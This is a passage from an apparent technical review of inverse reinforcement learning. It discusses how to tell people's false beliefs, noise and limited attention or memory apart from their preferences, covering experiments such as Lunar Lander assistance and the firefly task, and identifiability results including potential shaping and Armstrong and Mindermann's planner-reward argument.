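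The results with real demonstrations were mixed. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug of coffee, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Their true reward functions were unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency instead. A computer can't list every possible trajectory, so they checked how much each model's conclusions changed from one sample of trajectories to another. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent for samples of up to 100 trajectories, and the two models were equally consistent at 300 and 1,000. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. They attribute this to a few demonstrations that fell in sparse regions and dominated the softmax estimate. That would keep the estimate consistent across samples even if it were wrong.

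LESS saves the analyst from sorting options into groups by hand, but it still needs the right features for judging similarity. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that if people distinguish between options by something the robot can't measure, then even people who follow LESS may look like softmax choosers. The features must reflect how similar the options seem to the person. A traveller who knows that the red bus and the blue bus run on the same route sees them as duplicates, but one who thinks the red bus is an express sees two different options, and may take the red bus every day for that reason.

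## The case for explaining human error by false beliefs

A traveller who takes the red bus every day because they wrongly believe it is an express is making a systematic mistake. Their choice would be sensible if the belief were true. On the second view of human error, much of what looks like noise is people acting sensibly on false beliefs. An analyst who treats this behaviour as noise may misjudge what people want, and also discards evidence about what they believe.

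The misinformed commuter shows how much worse a model can fit when it leaves out a false belief. She thinks the connection waits on 20 percent of mornings when it waits on 80 percent, so after discounting, the fast train has a Q-value of 0.5 for her and the direct train a Q-value of 1. At β = 3 she goes direct about 82 times in 100. Suppose an analyst knows her rewards but assumes that she also knows how often the connection waits. The fast train then has a Q-value of 2, so no positive β predicts that she will usually go direct, and the analyst's best option is to set β to 0, which predicts that she chooses each train half the time. (A β of −1.5 would fit perfectly, but it would mean that she seeks out the worse train.) Her record over 100 mornings is about four billion times more likely under the model with the false belief than under the model with β = 0.

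The two models also make different predictions. If the operator guarantees the connection for one day and she trusts the guarantee, the fast train's Q-value rises to 2.5. The belief model then predicts a 99 percent chance that she will take it, while the coin model still predicts 50 percent. If the belief model is right, someone could also help her just by convincing her of the real figure, which should raise her use of the fast train from 18 percent to 95 percent.

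People who hold this view mostly keep the softmax formula. They use β for whatever scatter is left once beliefs have explained the pattern.

### Lunch at a closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

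The simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each person's beliefs about the current state are probabilities that each place is open. The person updates these on seeing a place, and chooses steps by softmax. The person may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and a step of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when day 30 comes.

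In this model, a "sophisticated" person foresees the change of mind and takes a longer route to the vegetarian cafe to avoid the donut store. A "naive" person doesn't foresee it, so they take the shortest route, pass the donut store and give in. The naive person therefore also has a false belief, in this case about their own later choices.

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues gave equal prior weight to many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise, and computed how likely the observed walk was under each. Suppose someone takes the long way to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. They might be avoiding donuts, or choosing very noisily, or they might have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The method keeps all of these possibilities, and what it infers about preferences depends on what the person believed. The walk is evidence that they like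 noodles if they were confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of ordinary people who saw the same walks. In one experiment, 71 people each explained one of two walks in their own words. For each walk, the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, and false beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation. One participant wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location" of the donut store.

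In another experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, where going to the cafe meant a long detour. The model gave a probability of 59 percent that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants thought so too. This near-even split only weakly supports the model's particular answer, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, because counting would favour the donuts. The experiments all test the model against participants' judgements, which could rest on the same assumptions as the model and be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

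### Food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test of the same idea in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In an animation, a hungry student leaves his office, from which he can see a Korean food truck but not a second parking space behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

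The student's path is so informative because the experimenters know what he could see and when. He walked away from an available truck, so he was hoping for something better. He turned round as soon as he saw the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for that one. Walking takes effort, which rules out idle wandering. A model that treats the whole path as noise around the shortest route to the Korean truck supports none of these inferences.

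Baker and colleagues modelled the reasoning as Bayesian inference about a planner in a partially observable world. The planner sees what is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and chooses actions by softmax. Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in each of 73 scenarios, which varied the layout, the trucks and the path. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

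| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's motion, with ten fitted weights | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row matters most for the argument about noise. This model has softmax errors and accurate beliefs, as in standard IRL, and Baker and colleagues fitted its β separately. Unsurprisingly, it couldn't predict the belief ratings at all, but it also did worse on desires. Leaving out beliefs therefore makes the inferred preferences less accurate, which matters even to someone interested only in preferences. The motion-cue model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, though its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each.

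In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out the carts' locations from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model without false beliefs.

These are high correlations, but they describe how people interpret others. The student was a triangle on a screen, and the best-fitting β of 2.5 describes how much noise onlookers expect in his choices. Baker and colleagues also generated 78 scenarios and left out five that didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent, so the test doesn't cover behaviour that makes no sense under any belief. Rawat and Rust still think this line of work is useful to IRL because it offers a way to model beliefs separately from states.

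### Fitting a person's idea of how things work

The student was wrong about where a truck was, and he corrected his mistake as soon as he looked. A false belief about what one's actions do is harder to detect and lasts longer. Reddy and colleagues developed a method called inverse soft Q-learning for finding such beliefs. They cite a classic finding in cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. Someone who underestimates inertia will brake too late every time.

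A person's expectations about what their actions will do show up only in the actions they choose. Fitting dynamics to a record of what happened after each action would recover the real dynamics, not the ones the person expected. Reddy and colleagues therefore reversed the usual problem by giving people tasks with known rewards and looking for the dynamics under which the observed actions would be near-optimal.

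In the notation used here, each task i has its own reward function R_i and its own soft Q-values Q_i, while all the tasks share one set of believed dynamics. The method chooses the Q-values and the believed dynamics so as to maximise

Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a | s)

where the inner sum runs over the actions the person took in task i, and π_i is the softmax policy for Q_i. Without any further condition this would be useless. The Q-values could simply rise for whatever the person did, and the dynamics wouldn't matter. The condition is that the Q-values must follow from the beliefs through the soft Bellman equation. Define the soft Bellman error as

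δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ P_believed(s′ | s, a) [ R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′) ]

Then δ_i(s, a) must be zero for every task, state and action, so an action can look attractive only under a belief that it leads to a good outcome.

An exact constraint of this kind is hard to impose when a neural network represents the Q-values, so Reddy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimised

−Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s,a δ_i(s, a)²

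where ρ sets how heavily violations count. In problems with continuous states, they checked the penalty only at sampled states and actions, and assumed that the person expects a single definite outcome from each action. A conference reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues remarked that the Bellman equation thereby becomes a second objective for the fit to trade off against the first. If ρ is too small, the Q-values can drift away from anything the fitted beliefs would justify.

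Even with the constraint, many beliefs can explain the same actions. With only one task, a degenerate solution is that the person believes their actions lead straight to the target. For example, if someone trying to reach the top-right corner of a grid keeps pressing "left", the fitted belief can be that "left" takes them there in one jump.

Reddy and colleagues used two remedies. One was to collect behaviour on several tasks. If the same person also presses "left" when the target is at the bottom, the jump to the top-right corner no longer explains what they do, and the fit has to find dynamics that make sense of both. The other was a prior on "action intent". It assumes that the person is confused only about which action is which:

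P_believed(s′ | s, a) = Σ_a′ P_real(s′ | s, a′) f(a′ | s, a)

Here f(a′ | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s intends the effect that a′ really has. This limits the person's expectations to what some real action could bring about in one step, which excludes jumps across the grid. It also excludes some beliefs that people might have, such as that a moving object will stop immediately when they let go of the controls.

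### Tests with simulated people

The first test was a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, where any square could be the target. One simulated user had the action labels scrambled in the same way everywhere, so that "left" might always mean down. A second had them scrambled differently in different squares. The method recovered both users' beliefs more accurately with more tasks, and did better with the first user. The action-intent prior also helped with the first user, but its effect on the second was mixed.

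In a second test, a simulated user steered a point towards a target with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that they controlled velocity and that inertia didn't exist. The user's paths swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. Given 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, the method correctly inferred that the user expected all motion to stop between key presses.

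To infer what the user with uniformly scrambled actions wanted, Reddy and colleagues applied maximum causal entropy IRL to the user's demonstrations twice, once with the real dynamics and once with the user's beliefs, which they had learned from other tasks. Standard IRL failed to find the right rewards, while the version with the learned beliefs recovered them accurately. A reviewer had called this comparison unfair because standard IRL assumes accurate beliefs, and had asked for a comparison with a method that learns rewards and beliefs together. The paper includes such a method, a variant of an algorithm by Michael Herman and colleagues, which did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

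The two-stage method avoids the joint method's weakness by starting with tasks whose rewards are already known, which allowed Reddy and colleagues to identify beliefs. They report that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find. They connect this difficulty to a general impossibility argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann.

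### Twelve people and a lunar lander

In the experiment with real people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between players. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards.

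The game's physics depend on seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these numbers and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. Game speed mattered far more than the rest, so they searched over it separately. The best fit was a game slower than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces and gentler motion, which matched their observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

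They then used the fitted beliefs to help players. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected the lander to go and carried out whichever real action would bring it closest to there. It didn't need the locations of the flags. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (both p < 0.0001). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Without help, then, players felt that the game registered their button presses but didn't do what they meant, as one would expect if false beliefs caused their errors.

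Similar ideas are used in teaching. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Anna Rafferty and others, who infer a student's misconceptions from moves in educational games and choose hints to correct them. A β estimated from the same moves would show only that the student makes many mistakes, not which belief a hint should correct.

### Foraging and fireflies

Neuroscientists also want to infer a person's or animal's beliefs so that they know what to look for in the brain. Their method, inverse rational control, fits beliefs and rewards together. In the foraging task in *Inverse Rational Control*, food appears and disappears in two boxes, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue to whether it holds any. The animal can wait, walk or press a button to open a box. The simulated forager believed that food came and went faster than it did. At the first box, it expected food to appear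 with a probability of 0.2 per step and disappear with a probability of 0.1, when the true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05. It therefore checked boxes at the wrong times, although each check was reasonable given its beliefs. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) develops the same method to interpret behaviour and neural activity together.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and the subject steers to where it was and stops. There are no landmarks, so subjects must track their position from the apparent motion of the ground. Kwon and colleagues call a subject with a wrong model of this task "rational but not optimal".

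They first train a single neural network to act well for a whole family of subjects, each with different rewards and different assumptions about the controls and their own senses. The network takes the numbers that describe a subject as input, so it can immediately show how any member of the family would behave. They then adjust those numbers to make one subject's recorded behaviour as likely as possible. The experimenter can't observe what the subject perceived at each moment, so the method averages over many simulated sequences of perceptions. With data from 500 fireflies, the method closely recovered the true numbers for simulated subjects.

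This resembles the joint estimation at which the rival algorithm did badly in the grid world, but here the analyst assumes more. An inverse rational control model has only a handful of parameters, and the analyst assumes that the subject understands the structure of the task and gets only the quantities wrong. The model allows a forager to misjudge how fast food appears, but not to believe that the lights are irrelevant or that opening one box fills the other.

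Until recently, researchers mostly tested this method on simulated subjects. In October 2026, Chen, Noel and colleagues applied it to autistic and neurotypical people doing a version of the firefly task, in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*. Summary scores didn't distinguish the two groups, but the detailed paths did. Earlier models had assumed that both groups had the same goal and differed in how well they achieved it. Chen and colleagues allow people to have their own goals and assumptions. With real people, though, the true parameter values are unknown, so the fitted values can't be checked against them.

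### Overlooking and forgetting

If a false belief explains an error, we still need to explain where the belief came from. In two recent models, false beliefs come from limited attention and memory, and people plan well using what they notice and remember.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who can't attend to everything on the road. The driver picks a subset of the objects, such as two cars but not a patch of ice, and makes the plan that would be best if the road contained only those. A subset is worth choosing if it contains few objects and leads to a plan that works well on the real road, but habit also affects the choice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may tend to overlook ice. The softmax formula governs what the driver attends to.

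Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 such drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They recovered the habits about ice and cones well from the drivers' routes, but the habit about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually had good reason to attend to them. The most dangerous habits may therefore be among the hardest to detect in everyday behaviour.

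They also tried to explain a simulated driver who overlooks ice with standard IRL. They fitted β, a rate of completely random actions, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The fitted model was too noisy and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also crossed mainly the first of two icy patches, whereas the original driver had crossed both about equally often. So noise and a modest adjustment of the rewards can fail to reproduce the effects of a false belief about the road, though a more flexible reward function might have come closer.

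The method also worked on ten scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. It recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. Only the other cars followed paths that real people had driven, and the analysts knew the simulated drivers' rewards.

*More Than Irrational*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, is about forgetting. Its example is someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. In the paper's simulation, a user starts in a corridor, has to look at an object in a room at one end, and must then walk to the matching object at the other end. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. When θ is 0, the user looks once and walks to the right place. At 0.4, the user looks several times before leaving, and at 0.7 the user sets off, forgets and goes back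 to check. At 1, the user guesses without looking. All of these users plan as well as their memories allow, but the one who turns back would seem indecisive to an observer who assumed a perfect memory.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated θ from the user's movements as they happened. The error had fallen by 90 percent by step 45, and after 100 steps it averaged 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was easy because the simulated users followed exactly the model that the method assumed. Zhu and colleagues put the estimates to use by training an assistant that relied on them. The assistant could remind the user of the object or, at a higher penalty, tell them where to go. It mostly left users with good memories alone, gave reminders to the moderately forgetful, and gave directions to those who would have forgotten a reminder at once.

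### False belief or slow reactions

If a person's errors have a pattern that any of these models cannot represent another way, fitting the model will attribute that pattern to the person's beliefs. The Lunar Lander study is the best place to examine this because its players were real people whose beliefs were unknown.

Suppose a lander is descending at a steady 10 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. A player who knows this but reacts 0.3 seconds late fires the engine 7 metres above the ground and crashes. An analyst who assumes instant reactions will infer that the player thinks 7 metres is enough, and so believes the engine slows the lander by about 7.1 metres per second every second. Clumsiness could have a similar effect if it makes the player consistently early or consistently late.

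An analyst can also mistake ordinary noise for a false belief. The softmax formula that Reddy and colleagues fit has no β, which amounts to fixing β at 1, and the rewards are known, so only the inferred beliefs can adjust to fit a noisier player. Suppose the commuter knows that the connection waits on 80 percent of mornings but has a β of 0.5. She then takes the fast train 62 percent of the time. An analyst who fixes β at 1 gets the same 62 percent by supposing that she thinks the connection waits on 60 percent of mornings, which would lower the fast train's Q-value from 2 to 1.5. In the game, each button press matters less at a lower speed, so an analyst could also mistake a noisier player for one who believes the speed is lower.

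Reddy and colleagues' results don't exclude these explanations. Their assistance made the lander move 30 percent more slowly on average, which would help someone with slow reactions as much as someone with a false belief. Assisted players also switched between actions 84 times a minute, against 18 without assistance. Reddy and colleagues count this as one of the main benefits, but it suggests that the pace of the game had been a problem in itself. Players felt that the game didn't carry out their intentions, which could result from slow reactions as well as from a false belief. Each player's own data led to the same fitted model as everyone else's, but this is also ambiguous, since people share reaction times as well as misconceptions.

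So the study shows that the players' errors had enough of a pattern for a program to correct, but it can't show that a false belief caused the pattern. Running the game at half speed would have been more informative. In the example, a player who reacts 0.3 seconds late would fire at 8.5 metres at half speed and 9.25 metres at quarter speed, so the error would shrink towards zero. A player who overrates the engine would keep firing too late until they learned from experience.

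Other experiments come closer to isolating beliefs. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, people steered to a remembered target while the experimenters randomly varied whether the joystick controlled velocity or acceleration. The participants did not fully adapt, and a biased estimate of the joystick's dynamics explained their errors well. Because their hands and reflexes were the same throughout, this is better evidence for false beliefs than errors in a single fixed game. However, a reaction delay may do more harm with one kind of control than with the other.

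The most direct evidence comes from the brain–machine interface study *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, in which the subject moved a cursor by neural activity alone. The activity sometimes sent the cursor the wrong way even though it was consistently correct under the subject's own model of the interface. The researchers point out that they couldn't have discovered this from the cursor's movements.

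People also learn, which limits how much a false belief can explain. In the firefly experiments in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, both humans and monkeys adapted when the experimenters changed the joystick's sensitivity. Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay fixed, and defend this assumption for people who have had some practice but still find the controls unintuitive. One of their reviewers asked why a user who could see the results of each action would keep a false belief, and whether the user's difficulty might be choosing the right action in time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still improving, without assuming that their behaviour is near-optimal from the start. It proves guarantees for some preference-learning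 methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Reddy and colleagues themselves raise another possibility in an appendix. Players might know the real physics but lack the time or mental capacity to plan with it, and so use a simpler version. The fitted dynamics would then accurately describe the physics the players acted on, but not the physics they would describe if asked. Physics lessons would help players who misunderstood the game, but not those who understood it and couldn't keep up.

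## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences

The Lunar Lander players may have had false beliefs or slow reactions, and a better experiment might have shown which. The third view of human error starts from the harder problem that even a complete and accurate record of someone's behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences.

Suppose a man can cross an old bridge or go round by the road. The road is worth 4 to him. If he crosses the bridge safely he gets a prize, and if it gives way he gets nothing. He chooses the bridge on 73 percent of his walks. An observer who knows that he chooses by softmax with β = 1 can work out from the log-odds that the bridge is worth 1 more to him than the road, or 5. With no discounting, that 5 is the probability he assigns to getting across multiplied by the value he places on the prize.

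The man may think he has a 0.5 chance of crossing and value the prize at 10, or he may think he has a 0.25 chance and value it at 20. Both give an expected value of 5. Watching another thousand walks would let the observer estimate the 5 more precisely, but not tell which pair is right. The observer can still infer that the prize is worth at least 5 to him, because a probability can't be more than 1.

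Inference is even harder when the observer doesn't know β. At β = 0.5, the same 73 percent implies a gap of 2, so the product of value and probability is 6. A man with this β who values the prize at 10 and thinks he has a 0.6 chance of crossing behaves exactly like a man with β = 1 who values it at 10 and thinks his chance is 0.5. So the observer can confuse noise with belief even if he knows the value of the prize.

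### Counting the unknowns

The bridge example involves only one choice. A longer sequence of choices provides more evidence, but it adds unknowns faster than it adds evidence.

Take a problem with three states and two actions. There are six rewards, one for each action in each state. For each of the same six combinations, the person has a belief about how likely each of the three next states is. Those three probabilities must sum to one, so only two are free, which makes 12 in total. With the discount factor and β, there are 20 unknowns. The policy provides only three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state, because the probability of the second action follows from it. (A formula in Rawat and Rust gives 22 unknowns here. It counts all 18 transition probabilities, without the condition that they sum to one, but only three of the rewards, and it leaves out β.)

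With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|²|A| + 2 unknowns and |S|(|A| − 1) observable numbers. For 100 states and four actions, that is 40,002 unknowns and 300 observable numbers. The gap widens as states are added, because each new state is another possible outcome of every existing action.

Two of the unknowns set only the scale and zero point of the rewards, which don't affect what the person prefers. In the small problem, that still leaves 18 unknowns to determine from three numbers, and most of the 18 matter a great deal.

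### Rewriting a false belief as a preference

A count shows that there is slack, but not what can stand in for what. A short derivation shows that an analyst can always replace a false belief with a preference. Start with the Q-values of someone who acts on believed dynamics, with a reward that depends on the state and the action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_believed(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Add and subtract the same sum with the real probabilities, and group the terms:

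Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_real(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ [ P_believed(s′ | s, a) − P_real(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′)

The first of these two lines is the Bellman equation for a person who knows the real dynamics and has the reward function R′. The Q-values are unchanged, and V follows from them as before. The Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so these must be the well-informed person's Q-values. The two people therefore have the same policy in every state and at every β, whether they use ordinary or soft Q-values.

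The added term measures how much better the person expects an action to turn out than it really does on average. Misplaced optimism about an action therefore looks like a liking for it, and misplaced pessimism looks like a dislike. For the misinformed commuter, the term for the fast train is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) × 5 = −1.5, the same penalty for changing trains that the mistaken analyst attributed to her earlier. If the man at the bridge values the prize at 20 and thinks his chance is 0.25 when it is really 0.5, the term for crossing is −5. A well-informed man who wanted the prize just as much but disliked the bridge by 5 would cross equally often.

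Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result for soft Q-values. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, any dynamics, and any assignment of values v to the states. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the policy and has those values:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

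With the same v, this formula gives one reward for the believed dynamics and another for the real ones, and the two differ by the term derived above. But the formula works for any P. An analyst who assumed that the man gives himself one chance in a hundred would conclude that the prize is worth 500 to him, and would fit his behaviour perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the analyst has the person's beliefs right. In particular, if the reward function is unrestricted, no record of choices under one set of dynamics can refute the assumption of rational expectations.

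A preference can't always be rewritten as a belief, because beliefs have to be probabilities. The most pessimistic belief the commuter can hold about the fast train is that it will always make her late. The direct train is then worth 1 more, and at β = 3 she takes it 95 percent of the time. If she takes it on 999 mornings in 1,000, no belief about the connection can explain that, but a strong enough dislike of changing trains can. This gives the first view of human error a dubious advantage over the second, because an explanation in terms of preferences is always available, so finding one tells the analyst very little.

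The rewritten preferences can be odd, though. The man's supposed dislike of the bridge equals a quarter of the prize's value, so if the prize doubled, the dislike would have to double too. A real fear of bridges wouldn't grow with the prize, which is why watching people in changed circumstances can help separate beliefs from preferences.

### Potential shaping

Even if we knew what the man believes, we could not determine what he wants. Suppose we know he thinks his chance of crossing is 0.5. If he is indifferent to the crossing itself, a value of 5 for the bridge means that the prize is worth 10 to him. But the bridge would also be worth 5 if the prize were worth 16 and he disliked the crossing by 3, since 0.5 × 16 − 3 = 5.

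This is an example of potential shaping. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

In the example, the far bank has a potential of 6 and every other state has a potential of 0. The change adds 6 to the reward on the far bank and subtracts 0.5 × 6 = 3 from the reward for stepping onto the bridge. In general, the value of each next state rises by its potential, and the last term of the formula cancels that rise, so the Q-value of every action in state s increases by exactly Φ(s). The gaps between the actions' Q-values therefore stay the same, which leaves the policy unchanged.

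Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learning program extra rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Their extra reward depends on the state the program actually reaches, which keeps the best policy the same under any dynamics. The formula above averages over next states first, so it works only for the dynamics used in the average.

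Potential shaping is also the only way the rewards can vary without changing the policy, once the dynamics, γ and β are fixed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out this result and credits it to economists as well as to Cao and colleagues. The log-odds fix the gaps between the Q-values in each state, so two sets of Q-values that fit the same policy can differ only by one number per state. Putting that difference into the Bellman equation gives the shaping formula. The problem with three states has six unknown rewards and three observed numbers, which leaves three free numbers, one for each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend results of this kind to continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds.

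The observer would know even less if people never made mistakes. If the man always took the better option, his choices would show only that the bridge is worth more than 4 to him. Because he sometimes takes the road, the observer can tell how much more it is worth.

For any softmax policy, one choice of potentials gives a reward function that fits the policy without explaining it. If Φ is minus the soft value of each state, the new reward for an action is (1/β) log π(a | s). The man at the bridge then gets −0.31 for crossing and −1.31 for taking the road, and there is no prize. His reward for each action depends only on how likely he is to take it, so he has no need to think ahead. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits equally well whatever the discount factor is, so an analyst can't infer how much someone cares about the future from choices in a single environment without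 restricting the reward function.

### What economists assume to get an answer

Economists reached the same conclusion in a different way. John Rust showed in 1994 that choice data generally don't identify models of this type. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an analyst must also fix the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved shocks, and the value of one reference option now and in the future. Exactly one set of values for the other options then fits the data, but fixing these things differently gives a different set that fits equally well.

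If the man's shocks followed a normal distribution with the same variance as the Gumbel distribution that softmax assumes, crossing 73 percent of the time would imply a gap of 1.11, so the bridge would be worth 5.11. This differs only slightly from the softmax figure, but his choices between two options can't show which figure is right.

Behaviour leaves this much undetermined even though Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's beliefs are correct. They recognise that this assumption is strong and hard to justify, because someone who always takes the best action never sees what other actions would have led to, and so can't learn the real dynamics from experience. To solve this, they suppose that the shocks are independent over time. People in the same observable situation then make different choices, and each can learn from what happens to the others. That may be reasonable for careers, where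 people can see how their colleagues got on, but it is less convincing for a bridge that nobody else uses.

An analyst can still infer some comparisons from behaviour. If the discount factor and the shocks are fixed and the person's beliefs are correct, the analyst can work out how much better it is to take an option today and the reference option tomorrow than to take the reference option on both days. This doesn't require knowing what the reference option is worth in the future.

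To get a full answer, economists usually assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, for instance, the anchor might be replacing the engine, at the price of a new one. The soft value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = R(s, a₀) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

where a₀ is the anchor action. The analyst knows everything in this equation except the values, and there is one equation for each state, so a computer can solve for them all. The log-odds then give the remaining Q-values, and the Bellman equation gives the rewards.

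Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this assumes. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a model with the wrong anchor can still fit perfectly while getting the rewards and some of its predictions wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more to someone who wants to know what people value. If the analyst uses the crossing as the anchor and sets its reward to 0, they will infer that the prize is worth 10. If the crossing's true reward is -3, the prize is worth 16 to the man, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from his record of walks.

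Researchers in machine learning have tried to learn the division between reward and potential from the data instead. The best-known method, adversarial IRL, trains one network for the reward and another for the potential. Kang shows that it recovers only log π from the data, which economists already get from choice frequencies. Deriving a reward function from log π requires that the reward depend only on the state, that every action have a deterministic outcome, that the states be suitably connected, and that training succeed completely. Requiring deterministic outcomes excludes the bridge example and people who are unsure what will happen, whose beliefs are the ones in question.

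### Planners and rewards

Under the softmax assumption used so far, a person's mistakes can come only from noise or false beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that comes between what a person wants and what they do, including false beliefs, forgetfulness, biases and noise. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

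Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer or in more places can't help. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

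If behaviour alone cannot separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, the consequences for a machine that tries to help them could be severe. Tom Everitt and others proved a theorem about machines that don't know which reward function is the right one. Whatever such a machine does, it falls short of the best possible result on some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

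Most of these compatible pairs are absurd, and three are especially so. Consider a man who always crosses the bridge.

| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational (greedy) | To do exactly what he does, for its own sake | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He follows his policy like a reflex |
| Anti-rational (anti-greedy) | To avoid everything he does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

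The first is close to the trivial estimator. The paper's main result is that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out the third, even though nobody would take it seriously as a description of a person.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy, so the shortest compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. All three absurd pairs are easy to build from that program. The indifferent pair adds a reward of zero, and the greedy pair adds a short loop that searches for the highest reward. All three are therefore at most a few lines of code longer than the simplest compatible pair.

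The same method can reverse the preferences in any sensible account of a person. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So if "he wants the prize and pursues it fairly well" fits the man's behaviour, "he hates the prize and pursues what he hates fairly well" fits it too, and the second account takes only slightly more code.

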